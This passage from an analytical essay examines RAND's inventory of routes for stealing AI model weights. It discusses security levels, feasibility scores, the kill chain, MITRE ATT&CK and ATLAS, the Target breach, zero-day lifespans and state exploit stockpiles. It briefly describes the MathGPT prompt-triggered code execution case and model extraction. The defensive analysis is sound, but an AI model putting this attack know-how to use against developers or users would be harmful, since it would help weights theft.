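More seriously, all the scores assume a company at SL1, and RAND published none for a company at SL3 or SL4. The grid can therefore help decide which defences to consider, but it doesn't estimate how much they would reduce an attacker's chances. The claim that an SL3 system will "likely thwart" OC3 attackers is based on the experts' overall view of the SL3 benchmark.

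The SL1 benchmark is meant to describe a system that will likely thwart amateurs, but the grid puts amateurs' chance of success at 40–60% for three vectors against a company that already meets it. Both can be true, because an amateur who completes one step may fail at the next. But the grid doesn't show that the later steps would stop the amateur, and RAND considers SL1 inadequate against "all but the most trivial attackers".

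### Where judgement overrode the rule

RAND says the scores informed the benchmarks but did not determine them. The team also considered how defences interact and how many layers a system needs, and it revised the benchmarks repeatedly after talking to experts. The score table and the detailed benchmarks in Nevo and colleagues differ in several places.

| Vector | Level under the rule | What the benchmarks do |
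|---|---|---|
| Additional copies of sensitive data | SL1 | Control and search for copies from SL2 |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | SL1 | Add the first measures to make the model itself more robust at SL2 |
| Malicious placement of portable devices | SL1 | Train staff not to plug in untrusted devices at SL2; disable USB ports for unapproved devices at SL3 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | SL3 | Protect the place where weights are stored against eavesdropping at SL4 |
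| Extortion | SL3 | Give personal protection to executives and key staff at SL5 |
| Direct physical access | SL3 | Use guarded data centres from SL1 |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look, because other measures cover part of the same risk. Encrypting weights that travel over untrusted networks, which starts at SL1, makes a wiretap less useful, and the monthly search for unauthorized devices at SL3 could reveal a hidden microphone. Guarded data centres appear at a low security level because cloud providers already have guards, so their customers get this protection without doing anything.

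Extortion is harder to explain. It scores 4 for OC3, one of the highest scores among the vectors that enter at that level. SL3 includes an insider threat programme, with repeated screening of people who have access to the weights and training to help staff recognise an approach. But bodyguards and counterintelligence support, the measures aimed most directly at threats, aren't required until SL5. This may be because protecting people individually is expensive. If so, the SL3 benchmark leaves a risk that it should address under the rule.

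Other measures are not tied to a particular attack vector. The main example is confidential computing, which protects data inside a sealed part of a chip while the chip processes it. Nevo and colleagues put it in SL4 because of an overwhelming consensus among the experts, even though the technology for AI chips was not ready for production in mid-2024 and did not yet protect against physical attacks. They put honeypots, decoy systems meant to expose intruders, in SL3, although many experts thought them ineffective.

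The number of independent security layers, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, also comes from judgement. The scores don't imply these particular numbers, and the doubling looks like a rule of thumb.

When experts disagreed, Nevo and colleagues looked for a compromise. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access drops to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with a limit on how much data comes out, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. These limits may be workable, but they could not have been derived from the feasibility scores.

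### One operation or a hundred

Each score is for a single operation, but attackers can try more than once. As RAND notes, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises with the number of attempts. If each operation succeeds with probability p and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in n operations is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term in brackets is the chance that one operation fails. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n fail, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

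If a system stops 98% of OC4 operations, p is 0.02, and the system would surely meet the SL4 standard of thwarting "most" of them. RAND estimates that a top cyber power runs about 100 of these operations a year. With n = 100, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.87. The expected number of successes is two.

The same calculation shows how much variation a score of 1 can hide. Every probability in the first column below falls within that band.

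| Chance of success per operation | At least one success in 10 operations | At least one success in 100 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the risk from 100 operations below 10%, a defender would have to limit each one's chance of success to about 0.1%. The scale is far too coarse to show whether a system meets that limit.

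The chance of a successful operation against any one company could be well below 0.87, because a state has many targets besides AI companies. If it aimed only five of its 100 operations at a particular developer, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 10%. But more than one state may target the same developer. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, so 100 a year may be a low estimate for the largest powers.

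The assumption that attempts are independent is also weak. If an operation fails because the victim doesn't have a particular flaw, the same attack will fail again. If attempts were completely dependent, the chance of success would stay at 2% even after 100 of them. Real attempts fall somewhere in between. Attackers can switch to another route and learn from failure, while the defender may notice a failed attempt and fix the weakness.

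The rule for assigning defences is based only on single operations, so it doesn't account for any of this. That matters most for weak attackers, who are the most numerous. A trick that works once in 1,000 tries would score 1, but if 1,000 amateurs each tried it independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. A company that expects constant low-grade attacks should therefore probably adopt some defences earlier than it would under the rule.

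### Where the experts agreed and where they split

RAND found that experts disagreed relatively little about ordinary digital attacks, the first four categories in the table. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, and unusual access to data or networks. Side channels and large stocks of zero-days were especially contentious, although the zero-days belong to a category on which the experts otherwise mostly agreed.

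They also agreed more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about the two strongest, for which there is far less public evidence.

Most experts agreed that nobody could be very sure about AI-specific attacks. RAND argues that this shared uncertainty should worry anyone who wants assurances about security. The experts also increasingly agreed that insiders are a significant risk in many categories, including those that don't involve spies or bribes.

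The published scores don't show these differences. Model extraction, side-channel attacks and penetration of hardware security all have the same scores (1, 1, 1, 2, 3), even though the experts disagreed sharply about extraction and side channels. A score of 2 could mean that every expert chose 2, or that half chose 1 and half chose 3. A range next to each score would have made the grid much more informative.

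Experts disagreed most about the scores that most affect the upper security levels. Nine vectors become feasible only at OC4 or OC5. Seven of them are in categories where opinions varied widely, and an eighth, model extraction, is in the category where experts agreed they were uncertain. The ninth, intentional backdoors, is in a category with little variation, but even there the relevant scores are for the strongest attackers. The case for the defences that distinguish SL4 from SL3 is therefore weaker than the case for those at SL1 and SL2.

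The experts' views of the benchmarks followed the same pattern. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. RAND found the most controversy over measures that would seriously damage productivity, collaboration or company culture. Some of this disagreement was probably about whether the measures were worth that damage, which better feasibility scores wouldn't settle.

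### Are the ratings too low?

RAND gives several reasons its assessment may understate the threat. RAND assumes that state attackers have techniques unknown to the experts, and it expects new ones to appear. It also notes that public cases are only a subset of real attacks, and that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years.

The history of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, supports the first of these reasons. The technique became public only in the late 1980s, but according to RAND, IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew of it by then. An expert panel in 1980 that drew only on public research would have left it out.

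The complexity of computer systems is another reason to treat these ratings with caution, because experts can hardly rate attacks on components that nobody has thought about. In its summary of the interview with Nevo, 80,000 Hours describes computer systems as having millions of components, about 98% of which their owners have never heard of, though that figure is presumably illustrative.

Most of these arguments are about attacks missing from the list, so they don't show that the scores for listed attacks are too low. An unknown way of breaking encryption makes the overall threat worse, but it doesn't affect whether bribery deserves a 4. Hidden cases affect the scores only to the extent that the experts relied on public evidence, and the national security officials on the panel probably took some secret operations into account.

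RAND's warning about cost is a stronger argument, because states can reuse attacks they have already paid for. An expert who thinks in terms of market prices, such as $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser, would therefore underrate the ability of OC4 and OC5 attackers to use the listed vectors.

The scores also assume that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights secretly. A company's own government has other options, such as sending officers to the company's offices. RAND warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights than its analysis implies if their country's intelligence services have a history of operating domestically.

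Other features of the method, however, raise the scores. The experts rated the best attacker in each class against a victim with only basic security, and they counted partial progress as success. A leading AI developer probably has better security. In its 2026 follow-up on research insights, RAND observed that measures at the lower levels closely match practices most such developers might already follow. Many of the scores in the left half of the table are therefore probably too high for these companies.

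It is difficult to say which effect is larger, because the scores are hard to test. Checking the claim that OC4 attackers succeed with a vector 60–80% of the time would require a record of their attempts, including unnoticed failures. The states that mount these operations may have such records but have little reason to publish them. Secrecy also limits what the experts can share, since an official who knows of a relevant case may be able to tell the team only that it exists.

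In my view the grid deserves different amounts of trust in different places.

The scores for ordinary digital attacks by weaker attackers are based on a lot of experience and broad agreement, so a company can reasonably plan around them. It would do better to treat the scores for state operations involving spies, break-ins or radio emissions as a reason to consult a specialist.

The ratings' age is also a problem, because they reflect feasibility when RAND asked, and its report dates from mid-2024. The seven vectors marked with an asterisk, which the team expected to change fastest, are social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. Social engineering, password cracking and prompt-triggered code execution already scored above 1 for amateurs, so higher scores wouldn't add any defences under the rule. A rise would matter more for model extraction, because raising OC3's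 score from 1 to 2 would require the defences at SL3 instead of SL4.

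## How the inventory compares with MITRE ATT&CK and the kill chain

Security teams had standard ways to describe cyberattacks long before anyone listed the ways to steal model weights. The kill chain divides an intrusion into stages, and MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. A sister catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. RAND drew on both MITRE catalogues for its 2024 inventory but organised it differently, which made it easier to read and left some things out.

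### The kill chain

In US military doctrine, a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted the idea to computer intrusions for the defence company Lockheed Martin. Their version has seven stages:

1. **Reconnaissance:** the attacker researches and chooses targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
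2. **Weaponization:** the attacker packs an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and a remote-access program into a file such as a PDF.
3. **Delivery:** the file reaches the victim, usually through an email attachment, a website or a USB drive.
4. **Exploitation:** the attacker's code runs, by means of a software flaw or a user's mistake.
5. **Installation:** the code sets up a backdoor so that the attacker can stay inside.
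6. **Command and control:** the infected machine contacts a server outside, which lets the attacker work inside the network by hand.
7. **Actions on objectives:** the attacker does what they came to do, typically collecting, encrypting and extracting data.

An attacker has to get through every stage of the kill chain, so blocking any one stops the attack. If a defender has an independent 20% chance of stopping the attacker at each of the seven stages, the attack succeeds with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

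This is compatible with Nevo's view that security is a weakest-link game, because the attacker can choose the weakest route but still has to complete every stage of it.

Hutchins and colleagues also use the kill chain to argue that zero-days matter less than people think. In their example, one attacker tries three times in seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a new zero-day. In March the attacker reuses the zero-day with new packaging and a new delivery method. This gets past the earlier defences, but another measure stops the attack. By June the defenders have protection at every stage from weaponization to command and control. The zero-day changes only one stage, and the attacker's habits at the other stages give the defenders other ways to stop the attack.

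The kill chain paper concludes that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. I doubt this fully applies to model weights, because the argument depends on attackers returning repeatedly and reusing tools to save money. An OC5 operation, with its billion-dollar budget, may not need to save money, and what a developer learns from a successful theft comes too late to protect the stolen weights.

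### ATT&CK and ATLAS

ATT&CK sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is an immediate goal, such as first gaining access to a network, and a technique is one way of achieving it. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that runs the catalogue, describes it as "grounded in real-world observations".

The current version, ATT&CK v20, came out on October 13, 2026. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), its section on company networks covers 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 178 attacker groups and 57 campaigns. Separate sections cover mobile devices and industrial control systems.

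ATLAS is smaller but growing quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Its May 2026 data file has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, or about 170 counting sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so the total is probably higher by now. The paper also describes expanded coverage of AI agents, which can act with little human oversight.

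Two ATLAS tactics have no equivalent in ordinary network security. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that "AI Model Access" covers how much access an attacker has to a model, from sending it questions to holding its weights. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparations such as training a stand-in model to practise on. ATLAS therefore treats holding the weights as one position from which to attack a model, while RAND treats it as the attacker's goal.

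### Why RAND made its own list

RAND says that ATT&CK directly and indirectly influenced how it structured the attack vectors, and that ATLAS played a similar role for AI. It says it did not adopt their structure because it wanted to focus on the theft of weights and to spare readers outside the security industry unnecessary terminology.

RAND uses MITRE's case studies as evidence. One concerns MathGPT, an application that turned users' questions into computer code. An attacker wrote prompts that made the application run harmful code, and RAND cites the case under prompt-triggered code execution.

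The table below compares the four tools.

| | Kill chain | ATT&CK | ATLAS | 2024 weights inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of description | A stage of an intrusion | A technique, grouped by the attacker's immediate goal | A technique, grouped by the attacker's immediate goal | A route towards the weights, grouped by whichever feature is most practical |
| Evidence for an entry | None for individual stages | Observed intrusions | Real attacks, realistic demonstrations or research | A real case, a majority of experts, or several experts' testimony about secret cases |
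| Non-cyber routes | Very few | Very few | Very few | Bribery, extortion, armed entry, investor leverage and others |
| Rating of attackers' capability | No | No | No | A score from 1 to 5 for each of five classes |

The totals are hard to compare because the units differ. ATT&CK's 706 techniques and sub-techniques for company networks describe digital behaviour in much finer detail than RAND's 38 vectors, so the larger count doesn't mean that ATT&CK covers 18 times as much.

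ATLAS handles evidence better than RAND in one respect. Since September 2025, it has given each technique a "maturity" grade for the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for example, means someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. Adding a similar label to each of RAND's vectors would be an easy improvement.

The weights inventory clearly covers non-cyber routes better than ATT&CK or the kill chain does. ATT&CK's closest match to RAND's human intelligence category seems to be "Social Engineering", a technique added in April 2026. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes it as manipulation through any communication channel, including email, phone calls and help desks. That covers tricking an employee, but not paying or threatening one, or investing in the company to gain leverage. The kill chain also fits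 these cases badly, because an administrator who copies the weights for a bribe can skip weaponization, delivery and exploitation.

RAND's main addition is its capability scores. ATT&CK records which known groups have used a technique, which is useful, but a company can't learn from it whether some other group could. If no group is listed under a technique, perhaps none has been caught using it. RAND's scores are an attempt to estimate whether a group could use a technique, though they are shaky for the strongest attackers.

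### What the narrower list leaves out

RAND calls its vectors a subset of the kill chain, by which it means all the actions attackers take in a cyber operation. The list leaves out most of what an intruder does before getting in and between the important steps:

- researching the target
- keeping access after a restart or a password change
- sending commands to infected machines
- hiding from the defenders, or disabling their tools

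In April 2026, MITRE ATT&CK split its tactic for evading defences into two, "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to its *Updates* for that month.

Avoiding detection matters a lot when stealing weights, because a thief slowed by a limit on outgoing data may need to stay undetected for weeks. RAND's score table doesn't show how much better a state would be at this than a criminal gang.

The gap is smaller on the defensive side. The benchmarks include access logs starting at SL1 and decoy systems starting at SL3, both of which can reveal an intruder's activity. RAND says the missing parts of the kill chain influenced the security levels indirectly, through the experts' recommendations. That is plausible, but readers can't trace how those parts affected the levels.

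RAND also leaves out the skill of combining vectors creatively, which its scores capture only a little. Two attackers with identical scores could differ greatly in their ability to plan a whole operation. ATT&CK's list of techniques has a similar limitation, and MITRE has built a separate tool, Attack Flow, to address it. MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts* describe how the tool turns evidence from an incident into connected sequences.

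### The Target breach in both vocabularies

In late 2013, thieves stole data on as many as 110 million customers of the American retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) goes through the attack stage by stage. Target had not finished its own investigation, so the committee's staff relied on press reports and outside experts, and several details are uncertain.

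The thieves got in through Fazio Mechanical Services, a heating and refrigeration contractor. The table compares the staff's account with the closest entries in RAND's inventory.

| Kill chain stage | What the attackers did | Closest RAND vector |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Probably searched public web pages for Target's suppliers and the layout of its network | None |
| Weaponization | Probably hid malware in an email attachment | None |
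| Delivery | Emailed the malware to Fazio, stole its login and used it to enter Target's network | Social engineering; vendors with access to information |
| Exploitation | Ran malware that copied card data from the memory of checkout terminals | No close match, since the staff identify no software flaw |
| Installation | Spread from the edge of the network to sensitive servers, perhaps through a default account | Expanding illegitimate access |
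| Command and control | Kept a connection into the network for about a month | None |
| Actions on objectives | Sent 11 gigabytes of data to outside servers over two weeks | None |

RAND's list has a good match for only two of the kill chain's seven stages. The kill chain shows much more clearly where Target could have stopped the theft. Target's security software raised urgent alerts on November 30, when the attackers installed the program for moving data out. The data began leaving on December 2, so Target had about two days to act. It didn't respond to the alerts, and it had not allowed the software to delete the malware automatically.

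Target had also passed an assessment against the card industry's security standard that September. The tool it had bought worked, but people mishandled its warnings. Treating a security level as a list of measures to install can miss this kind of failure.

The final stage would be harder for someone stealing model weights. Eleven gigabytes is about 1% of a one-terabyte file, so the thief would have to send data much faster or for much longer.

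The case also shows that real attacks can be hard to classify with certainty. RAND lists the Target breach under two vectors. The first, "expanding illegitimate access", fits the Senate Commerce Committee's account well. Under the second, "services and equipment", RAND writes that the attackers got in through Target's heating and air-conditioning system. According to the committee's staff, the attackers used a contractor's stolen login, which gave access for billing, contracts and project management. The second entry therefore looks like a mistake, and "vendors with access to information", where RAND doesn't list the case, would fit better.

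This matters because RAND's rule assigns the three vectors to different security levels. Defences against expanding illegitimate access start at SL1, those against compromised services and equipment at SL2, and those against compromised vendors at SL3. One misplaced example probably didn't change any scores, but someone using the Target case to argue for a security level could arrive at any of the three, depending on which vector they chose.

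Attacks can also be hard to sort into the kill chain's stages. The committee's staff put the attackers' movement through Target's network under the installation stage, whereas Hutchins and colleagues mention such movement under actions on objectives. The staff also had to fit two break-ins, at Fazio and at Target, into a single chain.

### Which tool suits which user

RAND's inventory is more useful than ATT&CK or the kill chain to a policymaker deciding how well a company should protect its weights. The policymaker has to decide first which attackers the weights should be safe from, such as criminal gangs alone or also states, and only the inventory connects that decision to a set of defences. It also includes spies, bribes and break-ins, which a policymaker using a purely digital catalogue would overlook.

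A security team writing detections, the rules that make monitoring software raise an alert, should use ATT&CK, because an inventory entry such as "Services and equipment" is far too broad to turn into a rule. ATT&CK v20 offers 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics for company networks. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) explains that the strategies are general approaches to spotting an attack, and the analytics give the detection logic for a particular platform. The team would also need ATLAS for attacks on the model and its software, and the kill chain is still useful for reviewing an incident afterwards.

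Many AI developers will need both kinds of tool, because a company that commits to SL3 still has to build the monitoring. A published table matching RAND's vectors to techniques in ATT&CK or ATLAS would help, but there doesn't seem to be one. RAND does match its defences to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework, but that framework is a guide to managing security and doesn't list attack techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the 2024 report's five-step process for their own inventory.

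A table matching the inventory's attack vectors to ATT&CK techniques would need some updating. ATT&CK was at version 15 when RAND published its report, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Version History*, and has had five major releases since. Many vectors would match several techniques, and armed break-ins and investor leverage might match none. Even a partial table would be useful, particularly to the researchers who already use ATT&CK's tactics to estimate how much AI helps attackers, because they could apply those estimates to the theft of weights.

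## Data on software flaws, exploit markets and state stockpiles

Running unauthorized code, the first category in RAND's inventory, is one of the easiest to check against data. Security companies count the software flaws that attackers use, and researchers have measured how long some flaws stay secret. These figures support RAND's view that many attackers can obtain a single zero-day, but they provide much less evidence about the stockpiles of the strongest states.

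### Four kinds of flaw

RAND lists the four vectors in this category roughly from the easiest and least valuable flaws to the hardest and most valuable.

The easiest flaws to exploit are those the vendor has fixed with an update, or patch, that the victim hasn't installed. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked systems through flaws identified in 2010–2012, and reportedly earned $5.9 million. Toolkits such as Metasploit let people with very little expertise probe a system for known flaws.

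Other flaws become public before the vendor has fully fixed them, so a company can install every update promptly and still be exposed. Some are hard to fix because many products share the same design, and others because a fix would cut off customers with older devices. In a downgrade attack, for example, the attacker makes a machine fall back to an old protocol version whose weaknesses are public.

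An attacker who wants to break into a fully updated system may need a zero-day. The most valuable zero-days are in widely used software, because the attacker can use them against many victims. The hardest capability to acquire is a large and steady supply of zero-days, and RAND expects capable states to have one.

A single flaw can pass through several of these stages. In January 2021, a Chinese hacking group began exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft. Other Chinese groups were using it before Microsoft released a patch on March 2, and mass exploitation began a day later, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A company that took the full two weeks allowed at SL1 to install the patch would have been exposed for about ten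 weeks.

### How fast attackers use a published flaw

Attackers now exploit flaws much sooner than they used to. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's estimates that the average time from a patch to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts it at −7 days for 2025, meaning exploitation began a week before the patch on average.

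The average can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after a patch exists. If they exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and one flaw 115 days before it, the average would also be −7 days.

The security company Rapid7 uses a slightly different measure, the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. In its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median falls from 8.5 days to 5. The number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025.

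Most of RAND's patching deadlines look slow against these figures. At least half of the flaws in Rapid7's measure reached the government list in less than seven days. Seven days is RAND's shortest deadline at SL2 and its deadline for production systems at SL3. Attackers probably used the flaws even sooner, since the government can list a flaw only after it has been exploited.

But attackers exploited only about 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, and a flaw exploited somewhere in the world has not necessarily been used against a particular AI developer. The data support shorter deadlines for fixing the few flaws that attackers are using, but don't show that a company must install every update within a day or two.

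### How long zero-days stay secret

The most detailed evidence on the lifespan of zero-days comes from an earlier RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). It analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, supplied by a source given the pseudonym BUSBY. More than half of the flaws were still not publicly known when data collection ended in March 2016.

The lifespan estimates cover 127 of the exploits and come from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. This method can include flaws that were still secret at the end of the study, which a simple average of completed lifespans would leave out.

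| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average life after discovery | 6.9 years |
| Point by which a quarter of the flaws had become public | 1.5 years |
| Point that a quarter of the flaws outlived | 9.5 years |
| Average life of flaws bought from outsiders | 1.4 years |
| Share of a stockpile that others found and disclosed within a year | 5.76% (median) |
| Time to write a working exploit after finding the flaw | 22 days (median) |

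The researchers found no feature of a flaw, such as its type or the platform it affected, that reliably predicted a long life. They may have had too few cases to detect one.

How fast a stockpile loses its value is also uncertain. If flaws became public at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13.5% of them each year, more than twice the 5.76% in the table. The measured overlap also varied greatly with the period chosen, from 0.87% over 90 days to 40% over the full 14 years. A state with 50 zero-days might therefore lose either about three or about seven a year. Either loss seems manageable for a state that keeps finding or buying new zero-days.

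Two larger limitations make the study's 5.76% figure a poor guide to how often rival states hold the same zero-day. The study's exploits came from one source, whose flaws may have been unusually hard to find. The study also counted a flaw as dead only once it became public, so a flaw that two governments had secretly discovered would still count as alive.

Conditions have also changed since 2016. DeSombre Bernsen interviewed about 30 people from governments and the exploit industry, and several said that researchers increasingly discover the same flaws independently because a few large companies make most of the products people use. The study gives no rate to compare with the 2017 figure. Interviewees said that creating an exploit for a widely used product now takes six to 18 months. That includes the search for the flaw, which the 22-day median leaves out, but they also said that development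 had slowed since the early 2000s, when it took days or weeks.

### Counts of zero-days in use, and what they miss

Each March or April, Google publishes a count of the zero-days that attackers used in the previous year before a patch was available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, the latest full year, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The 2025 count mostly predates any effect of AI systems that find flaws, which Google expected to help both attackers and defenders in 2026.

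Confirmed or likely criminal groups used nine of the 90 zero-days, and Chinese state-linked spies used at least ten. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance-tool companies, which sell mostly to governments, than to traditional state espionage groups.

The criminal cases fit RAND's scores for OC3 attackers, which are 4 for a single zero-day and 2 for zero-days at scale. One extortion campaign was exploiting Oracle business software by August 9, 2025, weeks before a patch existed. But nine zero-days in a year, spread across several groups, are far too few to give any one of them a large stockpile.

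Google traced fewer than half of the 90 zero-days to any attacker, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*, a news report on the count. The most careful attackers are probably responsible for a disproportionate share of the rest.

Google can count only the zero-days that someone detects. Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, is probably too low because most of these devices can't run standard monitoring software. They also found fewer attacks through web browsers, and suggest that browsers may have become harder to attack and attackers may have become better at hiding.

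Google's count of 90 zero-days could miss many others. DeSombre Bernsen's sources put the number of people who consistently produce zero-day exploits in the low hundreds worldwide. If 200 people each worked alone and took six to 18 months per exploit, they would produce about 130 to 400 a year. Some of those exploits would go unused, and several might be used in the same attack, so this is only a loose comparison with Google's count.

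A rising count is therefore hard to interpret, since attackers may be using more zero-days or defenders may be catching more of them. A low count for a particular state is even weaker evidence that the state has few zero-days.

### What an exploit costs, and what it costs a state to use one

In 2024, RAND put the market price of an individual zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. More recently, a former official at the White House's cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who didn't know the going rate might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that it could cost $750,000 to $1 million by the time it reached a customer through middlemen. These figures are one person's illustration rather than a broker's price list, but they fall within RAND's range.

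Several interviewees said exploit prices were rising, mainly because large technology companies have made their products harder to attack. An attacker often needs to chain several exploits to take over a modern phone or company system, so the price of one flaw can understate the cost of a break-in.

If an exploit costs $1 million, an OC3 operation could buy one with its whole budget, and an OC4 operation could buy ten with its $10 million. This comparison is useful for a criminal gang that starts with no exploits, but it understates the resources of a state that can reuse exploits it already owns.

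The extra cost of using an exploit once more is the cost of running the operation plus the risk of losing the exploit:

C = R + qV

where C is the extra cost, R is the cost of running the operation, q is the chance that this use exposes the flaw, and V is the value the state would lose if that happened. Suppose the exploit is worth $1 million and each use has a 2% chance of exposing it. The expected loss is $20,000 per use, one-fiftieth of the purchase price.

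The risk may deter a state from using its best exploit on a minor target, since V includes the value of all the other operations that depend on the exploit staying secret. But $20,000 is trivial to a state that badly wants a set of model weights.

China may lose less than the United States when a flaw becomes public. DeSombre Bernsen says American buyers greatly value stealth, while Chinese agencies tolerate exposure and pass discovered flaws on to less skilled groups. Those groups can keep using them against victims who are slow to update.

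### How states build up a supply

Governments find some flaws themselves. RAND cites reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had discovered EternalBlue, an attack on a common file-sharing protocol, years before it became public. The US government also wants American products to be secure, so it has a formal process for deciding whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for its own operations.

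Governments also buy exploits from private companies. American agencies deal mainly with large defence contractors, which subcontract work to small research firms and individuals around the world. Some agencies have bought a company's entire catalogue to hide which exploit they wanted. In China, provincial and city police offices contract directly with local hacking firms, some of which sell stolen data as well as the tools to steal it.

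Theft is another source of exploits. North Korean hackers have targeted researchers to steal theirs. Chinese groups have used flaws from the NSA's arsenal years before the flaws became public, though it isn't always clear how the groups got them. In one case, DeSombre Bernsen suggests they may have found the same flaw independently or copied the NSA's attack after seeing it in use. Google suspects that Chinese spies behind a 2025 campaign stole technology companies' source code partly to search it for new flaws.

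China can also use the law to obtain information about software flaws. Since 2021, companies operating there have had to report newly discovered flaws to the government within 48 hours, and the government encourages them to include code that demonstrates the problem. When an engineer at Alibaba reported a serious flaw in the widely used Log4j software to its American maintainers instead, regulators suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months.

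The law could give the state access to many flaws. From 2017 to 2023, Chinese researchers reported 27% of the flaws submitted to the reward programmes of Apple, Google's Android and Microsoft. But many flaws reported this way will soon have a patch, so the state gets a constant flow of short-lived zero-days more than a permanent stockpile. That flow may serve a thief who needs 50 flaws in one particular month as well as a stockpile would.

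DeSombre Bernsen concludes that the United States cannot match China's supply by numbers alone. The evidence is indirect. For example, China's ten largest national hacking contests attract more than 11,000 participants on average, against 2,000 for the top contest backed by the US government. Many of the interviewees were anonymous, and those who sell exploits have an interest in describing a shortage. The study is good evidence that both countries have several sources of supply, but it doesn't show how many zero-days either one holds.

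### Encryption flaws that states knew first

States have sometimes had a longer lead in cryptography than in ordinary software. The NSA, for example, knew about differential cryptanalysis more than a decade before the public did. It used this knowledge to strengthen the Data Encryption Standard, an American government cipher, without revealing why the changes helped. Most other ciphers remained vulnerable to anyone who knew the method.

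The case of MD5, a hash function that turns a file into a short fingerprint, is less clear-cut. An attacker who can make two files with the same fingerprint, known as a collision, can transfer approval from one file to the other. In 2008, academics used this weakness to create a fake certificate authority, one of the bodies that vouch for websites' identities. In 2012, investigators discovered that a long-running operation had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate and spread spyware called Flame.

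The general weakness was public before Flame was discovered, although Flame's makers may have had a better way to exploit it. Flame is therefore better evidence that states can turn a known mathematical weakness into a working attack, and that old algorithms stay in use after researchers have broken them, than that states have a long secret lead over public research.

RAND expects only a few states to be able to break basic encryption schemes, and calls the capability very costly and rare. But it thinks a state that has the capability could easily use it 10,000 times a year. The access control system around the encryption may be easier to attack, because it often depends on ordinary software. A programming error there can let an attacker record passwords or predict supposedly random keys without breaking the mathematics of the encryption.

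### Why 50 zero-days are worse than two

A simple model shows how much the size of a stockpile matters. Suppose each flaw in a stockpile has a 5% chance of working against a particular layer of defence. The chance that at least one of k flaws works is

p = 1 − 0.95^k

With two flaws, p is about 10%. With 50, it is about 92%.

If n layers fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that they all fail is p^n. The table applies this formula to the number of layers in RAND's top three benchmarks. RAND doesn't estimate the probabilities, so the figures are only illustrative.

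| Chance that each layer fails | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) | Eight layers (SL5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 92% | 85% | 72% | 51% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

Extra layers work very well when each one is fairly strong. If each layer fails 50% of the time, going from two layers to eight cuts the attacker's chance of success from one in four to one in 256. If each fails 95% of the time, the attacker still gets through eight layers about two times in three, and the defender would need 90 layers to bring that chance below 1%. Against a very large stockpile, strengthening each layer is therefore more useful than adding weak ones.

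The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, which is unlikely if they share an operating system, a login service or a piece of encryption software. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the attacker has a flaw in something all the layers share. The chance of getting through becomes

P = 0.05 + 0.95 × p^n

With eight layers that each fail half the time, this gives about 5.4%, nearly 14 times the 0.4% in the table. Adding more layers can't bring the chance below 5%.

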